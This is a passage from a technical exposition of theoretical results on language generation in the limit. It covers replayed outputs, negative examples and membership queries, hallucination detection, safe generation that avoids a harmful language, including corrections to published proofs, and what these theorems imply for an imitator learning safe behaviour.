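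Non-uniform generation can fail when the adversary replays the learner's outputs as examples, because the learner can't tell when it has seen enough real ones. Suppose the collection contains the set of all positive integers and, for each n, a language M_n made up of the integers from 1 to n, zero and all the negative integers. Suppose also that the learner's bound for the positive integers is 100, meaning that if they are the target, every output must be valid and new once it has seen 100 different examples. The adversary shows 1 to 100 and then replays every output. The learner must keep producing new positive integers in case the target is the set of positive integers. But the same data could appear if the target were M_100, which contains none of these outputs. Since each replayed output is a new example, the number of different examples eventually passes any bound for M_100, and the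 learner fails on that language.

This does not rule out generation in the limit, because 0 must eventually appear if the target is M_100. If the learner has never output 0, this example cannot be a replay. Racca and colleagues' algorithm, Witness Protection, applies the same idea to every countable collection, using only membership queries. It counts an example as evidence only if it has not already output that string. When a candidate contains strings that an earlier one lacks, the algorithm reserves one of these strings and does not output it while both candidates fit the evidence. If the adversary later shows the reserved string, the algorithm can count it as evidence and eliminate the earlier candidate.

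For some uncountable collections, however, a single replayed example is enough to make generation impossible.

### Three languages that defeat a learner

Replay is most harmful when the learner must name one of the candidate languages, a setting Racca and colleagues call proper generation. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every language it names is contained in K. The adversary may show any string from any language the learner has named.

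Racca and colleagues found a collection of four languages for which this is impossible. Li and Zhang reduced the number to three in September 2026 while building GenLimitLib, their library of computer-checked proofs, which covers 30 papers on generation in the limit. They reused a collection with which Kleinberg and colleagues had studied learners that remember only their latest guess. In one version, each language contains all the negative integers and two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

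- L_1 also contains 2 and 3.
- L_2 also contains 1 and 3.
- L_3 also contains 1 and 2.

The adversary first shows −1. Suppose the learner names L_1. The adversary then shows 1, 2, 3, −2, −3, −4 and so on. There are two possible explanations:

- K is L_2. The numbers 1 and 3 are valid, and 2 is a replay from L_1.
- K is L_3. The numbers 1 and 2 are valid, and 3 is a replay from L_1.

The data are the same in both cases, so the learner makes the same choices. To succeed in both, it would eventually have to name a language contained in both L_2 and L_3. No candidate is, because L_2 and L_3 share only the negative integers and 1, and every candidate contains two positive integers. The learner therefore fails on at least one of the two targets. If it had named L_2 or L_3 first, the adversary could have done the same with the other two languages.

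Without replay, the learner could identify K as soon as two positive integers had appeared. If it could output single strings, it could choose negative integers and never err, with or without replay. The difficulty arises because the learner must choose a whole candidate, which may contain strings it has no reason to trust.

Li and Zhang used this example to find exactly which finite collections allow proper generation under replay by a learner that makes no random choices. For every possible first example x, there must be a first answer, L_j, that passes the following test:

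1. Take all the candidates that contain x, and remove the members of L_j from each.
2. Group together the candidates that have the same strings left.
3. Check that, for each group, some language in the collection is contained in every candidate in the group.

The candidates in a group differ only inside L_j, where any string could be a replay, so the adversary can make them impossible to tell apart. In the example, removing the elements of L_1 from either L_2 or L_3 leaves {1}, and no candidate is contained in both. Adding the set of negative integers to the collection would solve the problem, because all three languages contain it. Every collection of two languages passes the test, so the smallest collection that can fail has three.

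When a suitable first answer L_j exists, the learner uses only examples outside L_j and eliminates candidates that lack them. It then looks for a group whose remaining strings belong to every surviving candidate. If it finds one, it names a language contained in the whole group; otherwise, it names L_j again. Any invalid strings in its later answers already belong to L_j, so replaying them cannot mislead it further. With N candidates, it changes its answer at most N times.

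## What do negative examples and feedback add?

Negative examples are strings from outside K, labelled as invalid. If every invalid string eventually appears with such a label, a learner can achieve exact breadth for every countable collection. Negative examples keep the learner from getting stuck on a guess that overgeneralises, because a single one refutes any guess that contains it.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove the theorem using Gold's result that labelled data make every countable collection identifiable. The adversary shows every possible string with a truthful label, and the learner follows this procedure at each step:

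1. Find the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far.
2. Pick a positive integer n at random, from a distribution that gives every positive integer some probability.
3. If the nth possible string belongs to that candidate and has not yet appeared, output it. Otherwise, return to 2.

From some point on, the candidate in the first step is always K. The other two steps can then produce every unseen string of K and nothing else. The procedure needs only membership queries.

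Labels also let a learner test its guesses. When the examples are random, Kalavasis and colleagues run an identifier on many small batches from one half of the data and check its guesses against the labels in the other half. They choose the smallest batch size at which fewer than a quarter of the guesses fail, then take a majority vote. This test wouldn't work with only positive examples, because a guess that was too large would always pass.

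### How complete the negative examples must be

The theorem assumes that the adversary eventually shows every string outside K, but some collections need far fewer negative examples. For the threshold collection, one negative example is enough to defeat Gold's adversary. The learner guesses Z until it sees a negative example, which never happens if the target is Z. After that, it guesses the threshold set that starts at the smallest positive example it has seen so far.

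For the collection of Z and the sets with one integer missing, negative examples can stop helping if the adversary may withhold a single one. Each of the smaller languages has only one non-member, so without it the learner has only positive examples, from which it cannot identify K.

Even infinitely many negative examples can be useless. Suppose the possible strings include English words as well as integers, but the candidate languages contain only integers. If every negative example is a word, the examples don't help the learner choose between candidates. In its survey of the literature, *Flood and Harvest* (2026) makes the general point that extra information helps to the extent that it can supply a negative example where the learner is uncertain. Examples of a harmful language may not do this, since they need not cover everything outside the safe set.

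Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from a large body of text, can supply the negative examples needed to reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. This is an interpretation of the theorem, which is not about trained models. The theorem requires a correct label for every possible string, but people and automatic graders judge only finitely many outputs and often just rank two answers. The learner in the theorem also searches a list that is known to contain K. Post-training instead adjusts a network's parameters, and the proof gives no reason to think that this would remove all the invalid outputs and keep all the valid ones.

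### Asking about the target

In Charikar and Pabbaraju's model, the adversary shows an example at each step, the learner asks whether one string of its choice belongs to K, and the adversary answers truthfully before the learner gives its output. These questions are about K itself, unlike membership queries, which ask about a specified language in the collection.

A learner that can ask a question at every step can go through all possible strings in order and collect a complete set of labels. Bai and colleagues show that it can therefore identify every countable collection, which also makes exact breadth possible. The number of steps it needs depends on K and the list but not on the order of the examples. In the earlier example of labelled data with K = L_3, the learner could not be right until it saw the label on 2. If it asks about 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, it gets that label with its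 fifth question, whereas an adversary choosing which labels to show could withhold it for a million steps.

A learner that can ask infinitely many questions can also generate from some uncountable collections. One example is the union of collections A and B described earlier, from which no learner can generate without feedback. The learner asks about −1, −2, −3 and so on, and outputs unseen negative integers as long as the answer is yes. Every language in A contains all the negative integers and no language in B does, so the learner eventually gets a no if and only if K is in B. After a no, it switches to ever larger positive integers.

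Bai and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any countable union of collections that each have a uniform bound. The learner assumes that K is in the first collection, waits for the number of examples that collection's bound requires, and then outputs new strings from the closure. It asks whether each string is in K and moves on to the next collection when an answer is no. If it reaches a collection that contains K, the closure lies inside K, so every answer is yes.

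Even with one question per step, a learner cannot generate from every collection. If the collection is all infinite sets of positive integers, the adversary can leave out of K every number it has not yet shown that the learner asks about or outputs, so it can truthfully answer no to each of those questions. A learner with no limit on its questions within a step could search until it found an unseen member of K.

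### A fixed number of questions

Bai and colleagues prove that any fixed number of questions adds nothing to what a learner can generate in the limit. Suppose a learner succeeds with at most three questions. A second learner can succeed with none. At every step, it reruns the first learner from the beginning and answers the first learner's questions from the sample, saying yes if the string has appeared and no otherwise.

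A yes is always correct. If a no is wrong, the string belongs to K, so it eventually appears and the answer changes to yes. This may change the later questions, but each correction moves the second learner further down an alphabetical list of the eight possible sequences of three answers. It therefore makes at most seven corrections. After the last one, all its answers are right and its outputs match those of the first learner.

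The same argument applies to identification and exact breadth. It fails with infinitely many questions because, at any point, there may be recent questions about strings that have not yet appeared.

However, even one question can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Charikar and Pabbaraju use the earlier collection in which each language combines a block of positive integers with either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. Without feedback, no fixed number of examples is enough for every language in it, but a learner that asks whether −2 belongs to K can then generate without errors.

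When the collection consists of Z and the sets formed by removing one integer from Z, the learner needs to ask a question at every step. It asks about a new integer and outputs it if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it has found the only missing integer. With a fixed number of questions, the adversary could answer yes to all of them and then show those integers as examples, leaving the learner with no uniform bound.

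Charikar and Pabbaraju define a generation-feedback dimension that is finite exactly when one question per step makes a uniform bound possible. Roughly, it is the largest number of different examples after which the adversary can still keep the learner from having an unseen string that is certain to be valid, whatever questions the learner asks. The dimension is infinite for the countable collection of sets that lack only finitely many positive integers, because the adversary can keep the learner from having such a string for as many steps as it likes and then include every larger number in K.

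In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) calculate how much a fixed number of questions can reduce the number of examples needed when the collection of languages is finite. The learner picks two remaining candidates and asks whether the target language contains a string that belongs to only one of them. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate. For three languages recognised by 10-state automata over a two-symbol alphabet, the general bound is 2^1000 examples, and one question reduces it to 2^100.

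There may be no question that eliminates half of the candidates whichever way it is answered. For example, take ten languages over the symbols 1 to 10, where L_i contains every string in which each symbol other than i occurs exactly once. Like the two languages in the earlier example, any two of these share exactly the 3,628,800 orderings of the ten symbols. Every other string belongs to at most one language, so an answer of "no" eliminates at most one candidate. After eight answers that each eliminate one candidate, two remain, and the learner still needs 3,628,801 examples to guarantee valid outputs, unless it asks a ninth question, which would identify K.

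Butoi and Cotterell suggest that their assumptions suit tasks in which outputs must follow one of a few known formats. A program can then check each string easily and reliably, which human raters cannot always do.

### Knowing that the errors have stopped

Feedback can help a generator settle on one set of outputs without enabling it to certify that the set is valid. Mansouri and colleagues call generation certifiable if the learner must eventually declare its output set valid, and may do so only when the set lies inside every candidate language that fits the information so far. They find that when the learner can make queries about K, requiring a stable output set no longer makes generation harder, but requiring certification still does.

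Without feedback, no stable generator exists for the collection containing Z and every set formed by removing one integer from Z. If a learner can ask a question at every step, it can identify K and keep K as its output set. If K lacks 1000, the learner can certify its output once it asks about 1000. If K is Z, the learner can never certify an infinite set. At any step, it has information about only finitely many integers, so any infinite set contains some integer i that it has neither seen nor asked about. The language that lacks i still fits all the examples and answers so far.

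### Detecting another generator's errors

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Sous and colleagues ask when an algorithm can tell whether a generator hallucinates. The adversary chooses K and the set G of strings that the generator can produce. G need not be one of the candidates. At each step, the detector sees an example from K and may check whether particular strings belong to G. It then guesses whether G is contained in K, and succeeds if its guesses are correct from some step on.

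With only positive examples, detection is possible for a countable collection exactly when identification is. Karbasi and colleagues prove this by turning each kind of algorithm into the other:

- Given an identifier, the detector takes the current guess and checks the first t possible strings. It reports a hallucination if any of them belongs to G but not to the guessed language.
- Given a detector, the identifier tests each of the first t candidates as if it were G. It names the first candidate that contains the whole sample and that the detector judges free of hallucinations. The sample eventually rules out candidates that lack a string of K, and the detector rules out those that contain strings outside K.

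Detection can therefore be harder than generation. In the threshold collection, let G be Z. Gold's adversary can use the same stages as before, ending each one when the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually report one in each stage, because K could be the current threshold set. But the target is Z, so G contains no invalid strings, and the detector wrongly reports a hallucination infinitely often. A learner can still generate from this collection without making an error.

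Detection is possible for the collection made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, though Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give it as another example where detection is impossible. The set {i} is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because no smaller language in the collection contains i. A detector can guess that K consists of the multiples of the smallest example so far, and this guess is eventually correct.

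If the adversary instead shows every possible string with a truthful label, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector reports no hallucination until it finds a string in G that is labelled invalid, and it reports a hallucination from then on. Negative examples that the generator cannot produce therefore don't help. The method does not use the list of candidates or identify K. A report of a hallucination is certain, but a report of none is always provisional, because an invalid string in G may not have appeared yet.

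Karbasi and colleagues see these results as theoretical support for training with human feedback. They interpret each candidate as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true in that world. But this interpretation can make labels unnecessary. If the possible strings include the negation of every statement, and each world contains either a statement or its negation but never both, then learning that a statement is true reveals that its negation is false. A complete list of truths would therefore determine the label of every string, and a detector could succeed with positive examples alone. The impossibility result applies only when the candidates lack this structure.

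The definition of hallucination is also strict, because a generator counts as hallucinating if G contains even one invalid string. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could instead test whether the density of invalid strings exceeds a chosen threshold. They also leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs and whether detection would still work if some labels were wrong.

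## Can a learner avoid a harmful language that it must also learn from examples?

A learner can avoid a harmful language if every possible pair of target and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. Without that guarantee, there are countable collections on which every learner fails. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos introduced the problem and proved both results in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (2026). They also claimed that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. That claim is false for some collections and its proof contains an error, but a weaker version is true.

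### The game with two languages

The adversary picks the target language K from one list of infinite languages and a harmful language H from another. The safe strings, those in K but not in H, form the language K minus H. At each step the adversary shows the learner a string, labeled 1 if it comes from K and 0 if it comes from H. Every string in K must eventually appear with label 1, and every string in H with label 0. A string in both languages therefore appears with both labels, possibly millions of steps apart.

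What the learner must do from some step on depends on how many strings are safe:

- If K minus H is infinite, it must output an unseen string of K minus H at every step.
- If K minus H is finite or empty, it must output a special stop symbol at every step.

The second rule is needed because a finite safe language eventually runs out of unseen strings.

### Examples that later prove harmful

A string labeled 0 is unsafe, but the learner can't conclude that a string labeled 1 is safe, because the same string may appear later with label 0.

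Suppose K is the set of positive integers and H is the set of even ones, so the odd numbers are safe. The adversary shows 2 and 4 with label 1, then 2 with label 0, 6 with label 1, 4 with label 0, 8 with label 1 and so on, with odd numbers in between. At every step, some even number has appeared only with label 1. A learner that counts such numbers as safe will therefore always find the correct answer, the odd numbers, inconsistent with the data.

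This breaks the argument for critical languages, which requires the true language to be consistent with every sample. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that K minus H may not be. The learner can instead keep two lists, testing candidates for K only against the strings labelled 1 and candidates for H only against those labelled 0. K and H are then always consistent with their own lists, but the learner still has to combine its guesses for the two.

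### When every difference is infinite

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that a learner can generate safely if every candidate for K contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner prefers a guess for K that is too small and a guess for H that is too large. If its guess for K lies inside K and its guess for H contains all of H, any string in the first guess but not the second is safe. The assumption guarantees infinitely many such strings, so the learner always has another one to generate.

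The critical-language algorithm supplies the guess for K, since it eventually chooses a language inside K. For H, Anastasopoulos and colleagues choose the largest consistent candidate. But consistent candidates need not be nested, so there may be no largest one. The learner can instead choose the first consistent candidate on the list for H. This rule failed at identification because it can settle on a superset of the right language, but a superset of H is harmless here.

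This learner can run using only membership queries. It can use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of the algorithm that compares only finite parts of the candidates, and keep searching until it finds an unseen string outside its guess for H.

For example, let K come from the threshold collection, and let the candidates for H be the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 4 and so on, in that order. The difference K \ H is always infinite. Suppose K is Z and H is the multiples of 6. Every harmful example is even, so the learner's guess for H is always the multiples of 2, and it outputs only odd integers, all of which are safe. The learner never finds out that 2, 4 and 8 are also safe, and even if it output every odd integer, it would cover only three fifths of the safe integers. It also never identifies K, since identification is impossible for the threshold collection.

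Anastasopoulos and colleagues mention another easy case, in which K and H share only finitely many strings. If the learner knows this, it can ignore H and run an ordinary generator for K. The adversary eventually shows all the shared strings, and after that every unseen string of K is safe.

If some differences may be finite or empty, guessing a small language for K and a large one for H can leave the learner with nothing to output. In the example, if Z comes first in the list of candidates for H, no string the learner sees ever rules it out. The learner therefore treats every integer as possibly harmful and outputs the stop symbol forever, even though five sixths of the integers are safe.

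### When there may be nothing safe

A better rule cannot always fix this. Suppose the learner knows that K is Z and that H is either Z or one of the threshold sets. If H is L_i, every integer below i is safe, but if H is Z, no integer is safe and the learner must output the stop symbol. The adversary can adapt Gold's strategy while also showing every integer with label 1. In stage s, starting with s = 0, it shows −s with label 0, then continues counting upward through the harmful examples until the learner outputs an unseen integer below −s. The learner must eventually do so because H could be L_−s.

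If some stage never ends, H is a threshold set and the learner has failed to produce the safe strings. If every stage ends, the harmful examples together include every integer, so H is Z and the learner has output infinitely many harmful strings when it should have stopped.

The earlier identifier guessed a threshold set once three examples in a row had left the minimum unchanged. A learner can use the same rule to output an unseen integer below the smallest harmful example at those steps, and the stop symbol at all others. It succeeds on every threshold set, but this adversary can make it output a harmful integer after every fourth harmful example. A learner that eventually outputs only the stop symbol avoids these repeated errors, but it withholds infinitely many safe strings on some threshold set.

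Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even if the learner has a set-difference oracle, which reports whether one language minus another is empty. The oracle doesn't help with the threshold sets because the learner already knows that Z minus Z is empty and that Z minus L_i is not, but doesn't know which of these languages is H. The published proof varies K as well as H. It requires a pair of languages, with K inside H, such that any finite samples from the two also fit a smaller pair with an infinite difference.

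### Naming the safe language

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also study safe identification, in which the learner must name K minus H. They add this language to the list of candidates for K so that the learner has a correct answer to choose, and prove that for some collections, no learner can succeed even then.

In the construction, K is Z. The harmful language H contains the non-negative even numbers and either all the negative integers or only those from −1 down to some −a (or none, if a is 0). The safe language is either the odd positive numbers alone or those numbers plus every integer below −a. The adversary waits until the learner names the safe language for the current a, then shows the next negative integer as harmful. If this continues forever, the safe language is the odd positive numbers, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

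The harmful examples are negative examples of the safe language, and complete negative examples would normally make identification possible. Here they don't, because the learner never gets confirmation that any integer is safe. The adversary shows every integer with label 1 whatever H is, and every unsafe integer eventually appears with label 0 too. Only the examples of H are informative, so the learner faces Gold's problem of identifying a language, in this case H, from positive examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues instead attribute the failure to strings outside both K and H, which never appear. Such strings can exist in general, but there are none here because K is Z.

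Generation is easy on the same collections. Every candidate for K contains all the odd positive numbers and no candidate for H contains any, so a learner that outputs unseen odd positive numbers never errs. At least for these collections, generating remains easier than identifying even when there is a harmful language to avoid.

### Is safe generation as hard as identification?

Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, because a safe generator can be used to build an identifier. To test whether L_i lies inside L_j, the identifier gives the generator examples of L_i labelled 1 and examples of L_j labelled 0. If the generator outputs the stop symbol, the identifier concludes that L_i lies inside L_j. It uses these tests to sort the consistent candidates, with smaller languages before larger ones, and names the first.

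The written proof covers a relaxed version of the problem, in which the learner may output anything when K minus H is finite or empty. In this proof, the identifier uses membership queries to check whether the generator's output belongs to L_i and not to L_j.

The error comes near the end of the proof. Some wrong candidates may precede K in the sorted list. Each lacks a string of K, so an example eventually eliminates it. The proof's conclusion is that K is first in the list after the latest of these eliminations. But if infinitely many candidates can precede K, there may be no latest elimination.

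The identifier can fail on the threshold collection when K is Z. Every threshold set is then smaller than K and belongs before it. Each one is eventually eliminated, but Gold's adversary can ensure that another always fits the sample. Once the identifier begins to consider threshold sets, it therefore names one at every step and never returns to Z. An earlier step of the proof has a similar flaw. It assumes a single time after which the safe generator is right about every pair of candidates, but success in the limit allows the time to differ for each pair and each order of examples.

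The relaxed claim is false, because relaxed safe generation is easy on the threshold collection, which no learner can identify. If K and H both come from that collection, K minus H is infinite only when K is Z and H is a threshold set L_i. The safe strings are then the integers below i. A learner can ignore the labels and output the integer one below the smallest example so far. If H is L_3 and the examples are 7, 5, 4 and 3, it outputs 6, 4, 3 and 2. Once 3 has appeared, every output is below 3 and new, so it is safe. For every other choice of K and H, any output is acceptable.

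The strict problem, with the stop symbol, is impossible on the threshold collection, so it needs a different counterexample. One is the collection containing Z and every set formed by removing one integer from Z. If K and H both come from this collection, K minus H contains at most one integer, so a learner that always outputs the stop symbol is always right, yet no learner can identify this collection either. The published proof relies on the stop symbol meaning that one language is contained in another, which isn't true when the difference is finite but not empty. A footnote in the paper sets such cases aside.

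The adversary's strategy does prove a weaker claim. If a learner can solve the strict problem with K and H both drawn from the same collection, that collection must satisfy the weak Angluin's condition, which Kalavasis and colleagues showed to be the condition for approximate breadth. If the collection fails the condition, it contains a language L such that any finite sample from L also fits a smaller candidate that lacks infinitely many strings of L. The adversary sets K equal to L and runs the same stages, with these smaller candidates in place of the threshold sets. Each stage ends when the learner outputs a string instead of the stop symbol. If there are infinitely many stages, H is L and no string is safe to output.

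Strict safe generation is thus at least as hard as approximate breadth. In some collections, whenever one candidate language strictly contains another, the smaller one lacks infinitely many of the larger one's strings. For those collections, the weak condition is equivalent to Angluin's original condition, and the claim about identification is correct.

Later papers have not discussed the error. Kleinberg and colleagues' work on counting mistakes describes safe generation in one sentence, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) only lists it among the variants of the original problem. Flawed statements and proofs are not unusual in this young field. Of the 405 claims in their library of formal proofs, Li and Zhang record 14 as inconsistent or contradicted in their current form and five as having a gap in the proof or an incomplete specification.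 They also repaired a gap in Charikar and Pabbaraju's proof about Pareto-optimal bounds without changing the theorem or the algorithm.

### Without the stop symbol

The relaxed problem is always solvable, leaving computation aside, if the learner knows one of the two languages in advance:

- If it knows K, it chooses the first consistent candidate for H that leaves infinitely many strings of K. If the true H leaves infinitely many too, this choice eventually contains H, and the strings it leaves are safe.
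- If it knows H, it ignores every example that belongs to H. The remaining examples are an enumeration of K minus H, and the learner can apply an ordinary generation algorithm to the infinite languages formed by removing H from each candidate for K.

If the learner knows neither language, even the relaxed problem can be impossible. Let the strings be the integers and the words a, aa, aaa and so on. K contains all the integers and either all the words or only the first n, for some n. H is either Z or a threshold set. In stage n, the adversary acts as if K has n words and H is L_−n. It shows all n words with label 1, so the only unseen safe strings are the integers below −n, and it waits until the learner outputs one of these integers. It then shows one more word with label 1 and the next negative integer with label 0, and begins stage n + 1.

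If every stage ends, K contains all the words and H is Z. The safe strings are the words, and there are infinitely many of them, but the learner has output a harmful integer in every stage. This failure does not depend on the stop symbol.

Taken literally, the theorem about identification assumes a safe generator that works for every pair of collections. These arguments show that no such generator exists for either version of the problem, so the theorem is vacuously true and implies nothing about any particular collection.

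Requiring the stop symbol can make the problem impossible even if the learner knows H. Let H be the negative integers, and let K consist of H plus either the integers from 1 to n, for some n, or all the positive integers. The adversary shows 1 and waits for the stop symbol, then shows 2 and waits again, and so on. If this continues forever, every positive integer is safe, but the learner has output the stop symbol infinitely often.

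| What the learner knows at the start | Any output allowed when too few strings are safe | Stop symbol required |
|---|---|---|
| K | Always possible | Impossible for some collections |
| H | Always possible | Impossible for some collections |
| Neither language | Impossible for some collections | Impossible for some collections |
| That every difference is infinite | Always possible | Always possible |

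### Limits of computation

All the failures so far come from a lack of information. Even a learner with unlimited computing power would fail, because the examples never determine which languages the adversary has chosen. A computer can also fail when it knows exactly what K and H are.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every pair of infinite sets, whether the first minus the second is empty, because such a program would solve the halting problem. In their proof, the first set is the natural numbers, and the second is the same set except that it contains 0 only if a given program stops. A single membership query about 0 would therefore reveal whether the program stops. Another example does not depend on a query that gives the answer. Let K be the non-negative integers, and let H contain every even number in K, plus each odd number n for which the program is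 still running after n steps. A computer can answer any membership query about H. K minus H is empty if the program never stops and infinite if it does.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude from the undecidability of emptiness that safe generation can be impossible for a computer even when both collections are identifiable. The conclusion is right, but it needs a stronger argument, because a learner in the limit may revise its output. In the example, the learner can run the program for t steps at step t, outputting the stop symbol until the program halts and large odd numbers after that. It makes only finitely many errors, even though it could not have decided in advance whether the program would halt.

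The harder problem is to tell a finite difference from an infinite one. Change H so that it contains every even number, and contains the odd number 2n + 1 unless the program prints something at step n. K minus H is now infinite exactly when the program keeps printing forever. For any learner that runs on a computer, someone could write a program that simulates the learner on this K and H, and prints something each time the learner outputs the stop symbol. There are two possibilities:

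- The learner outputs the stop symbol infinitely often. The program then prints forever, K minus H is infinite, and the learner was wrong each time it stopped.
- The learner outputs the stop symbol only finitely often. The program then prints finitely often, K minus H is finite, and the learner should have stopped for good.

The learner fails either way, even when the examples contain enough information to identify H. Suppose the programs are numbered and H also contains the negative of its program's number. That one example is enough to identify H, and K minus H is unchanged.

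A set-difference oracle removes this obstacle. Anastasopoulos and colleagues remark that with one, safe generation is possible if both collections are identifiable. If the oracle accepts languages with finitely many strings removed, the learner can, at step t, take its current guess for K, remove the strings already shown and the first t possible strings, and ask whether any remaining string lies outside its guess for H. If so, it searches for such a string and outputs it. If not, it outputs the stop symbol. Once both guesses are right, the answer is always yes if K minus H is infinite, and eventually always no if it is finite.

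## What do the theorems promise an imitator that must behave safely?

An imitator that learns to behave safely by watching someone else is in much the same position as the learner in the original game. Its strings are behaviours, the target language K is the set of safe behaviours, and its examples are demonstrations. Identification would mean working out exactly which behaviours are safe, but generation only means finding another safe one. The theorem for countable collections therefore implies that an imitator can eventually behave safely without ever knowing everything that is safe. (If it also sees examples of unsafe behaviour that may overlap with the demonstrations, it faces the harder game with a harmful language that Anastasopoulos and colleagues introduced.)

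The game requires every output to be new. An imitator likewise usually has to act in new circumstances, because circumstances rarely repeat exactly. If they did, it could repeat the demonstrated acts and would have nothing to learn.

### An unknown speed limit

Suppose the behaviours are speeds in kilometres per hour, written as rational numbers, and the safe ones are at least 0 and below some positive rational limit c. The imitator is given this rule but not the value of c, so its collection has one language for each possible c. After one demonstration at 42, c must be above 42, so every speed from 0 to 42 is safe. These speeds are the closure of the sample. An imitator that stays within the closure never makes an error, whatever c is.

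No finite number of demonstrations determines the limit c. If the fastest demonstration so far is 42, a limit of 42.001 fits the data as well as a limit of 100. The same is true of any finite sample, so none of the languages has a tell-tale and identification is impossible. The language with the lower limit also lacks infinitely many speeds that the other contains, so the collection fails even the weak Angluin's condition, and no generator can guarantee approximate breadth.

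To be certain of staying safe, the imitator leaves some safe speeds unused. If c is 100 and the fastest demonstration so far is 42, it doesn't use speeds between 42 and 100 until it sees a faster demonstration. Faster demonstrations narrow this unused range but never eliminate it.

The critical-language algorithm can use part of this gap, but only at the risk of choosing unsafe speeds. Suppose the true limit is 50, the algorithm's list of limits begins 100, 60, 50, and the first demonstration is at 42. The algorithm chooses a speed below 100 at step 1 and one below 60 at step 2, so either choice may be unsafe. From step 3 on, all its choices are safe, including any between 42 and 50, but it cannot verify this.

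### Errors that cannot be undone

For some collections, an imitator has no safe option like staying below 42. Suppose a machine has settings numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at most one of them is dangerous. This is equivalent to the earlier collection with one integer missing. Demonstrations of settings 5 and 8 don't show whether setting 6, or any other setting the imitator hasn't seen, is safe. Whatever rule the imitator follows, the first new setting it chooses is dangerous for some target.

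An imitator that tries the settings in order errs at most once, which is excellent by the theorem's standards. But if the dangerous setting destroys the machine, even one error is too many. In the game, the adversary shows the next example after an error, and nothing the learner does can stop it from reaching t*, the step after which all its outputs are valid. But a car that crashes may be unable to continue. The earlier bounds on the total number of errors have the same weakness, because they help only if each error is tolerable. The game also treats all errors alike. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise*, Butoi and Cotterell assume that a string is either in a language or not, so a scratched door would count the same as a fatal collision.

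An imitator could watch demonstrations and choose behaviours without carrying them out until its early errors were over. In the basic game, it would lose nothing by waiting, because the learner's outputs don't affect what it sees next. But it is hard to know when to let it act, because, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out, their algorithm cannot determine with certainty when it has reached the point after which it is always right.

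Li, Raman and Tewari distinguished three guarantees, and only uniform generation lets an engineer set a safe starting point in advance. The other two depend on K, which the engineer doesn't know. In the speed example, two different demonstrations are enough because at least one must be a speed above 0. Other collections may require far more demonstrations than anyone could collect, as the earlier bounds for finite automata show.

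### A safe set that is not on the list

All these guarantees require K to be in the collection. Suppose the vehicle also shakes dangerously between 30 and 31, so the demonstrator always avoids those speeds. Every demonstration still fits the assumption that all speeds below some limit are safe, so the imitator keeps treating 30.5 as safe, and no demonstration will correct it. Its supposed proof that 30.5 is safe depended on the collection as much as on the demonstration at 42.

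Lengthening the list makes it more likely to contain the true safe set, but leaves the imitator with fewer behaviours that it can prove to be safe. If the list includes every set of speeds below a limit with one small range removed, any speed the imitator hasn't seen might lie in a narrow forbidden range between two demonstrated speeds, so the closure contains only the demonstrated speeds. With the longer list, the imitator's errors would eventually stop, which the shorter list doesn't guarantee, but only the shorter list would give it a reason to trust any particular choice.

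An unsafe demonstration can also mislead the imitator. If c is 100 and a reckless driver demonstrates 120, an imitator that relies on closure treats 110 as safe from then on. The learners described earlier that tolerate errors in the data would eventually recover, but they too cannot detect when they have recovered.

### Cautious demonstrators and useless imitators

The original game requires the demonstrator to show every safe behaviour eventually, which no human driver does. For countable collections, a learner can still generate validly from any infinite subset of K. If the speed limit is 100 and the demonstrator never exceeds 60, the imitator remains safe but never learns to go faster. For some uncountable collections, however, Bai and colleagues found that one missing example can make generation impossible.

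Validity alone doesn't make an imitator useful. After a single demonstration at 42, an imitator that chose the speeds 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would satisfy the theorem, but the car would barely move. The results about breadth and density address this only indirectly, because they measure how much of K a generator covers, whereas a driver needs one suitable speed for the road ahead. A generator can cover half of K and still lack that speed, while one that covers a tiny part of K could be satisfactory if it includes a good response to each situation it meets.

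### Acting in a given situation

The prompted version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game comes closer to this requirement. At each step, the adversary gives the learner an example from K and a string called a prompt. The learner must output a string that begins with the prompt, belongs to K and has not yet appeared as an example. For an imitator, the prompt is the situation so far and the rest of the string is what it does next.

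The main theorem about prompts covers every countable collection, and the learner needs only membership queries, but every prompt must be robust. A prompt is robust if every language in the collection, not just K, contains arbitrarily long strings that begin with it. The learner chooses a critical language as before and searches it for an unseen string that begins with the prompt, and robustness guarantees that the search ends.

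The learner's outputs are all valid after the same step as without prompts, whichever prompts the adversary chooses. By then, the learner is generating from a subset of K, so it can respond correctly to a prompt even if no example has begun that way. An imitator would therefore eventually act safely in situations it had never seen anyone handle.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider a weaker requirement, that each prompt has at least one valid, unseen continuation when the adversary gives it. The learner's chosen language may then contain no such continuation, and the search would never end. The learner must therefore exclude such languages, but membership queries alone cannot show that a language has no suitable continuation. The second theorem also lets the learner ask whether a candidate is contained in a given regular language. The learner then picks the last language on its list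 that is critical and has a suitable continuation. K eventually meets both conditions, so the choice is either K or a subset of it. For context-free grammars, an algorithm can answer these containment questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open exactly what is possible in general under the weaker requirement.

Both theorems assume that a safe continuation exists. A car already moving too fast towards a wall may have none, and an imitator's own earlier errors can put it in such a position.

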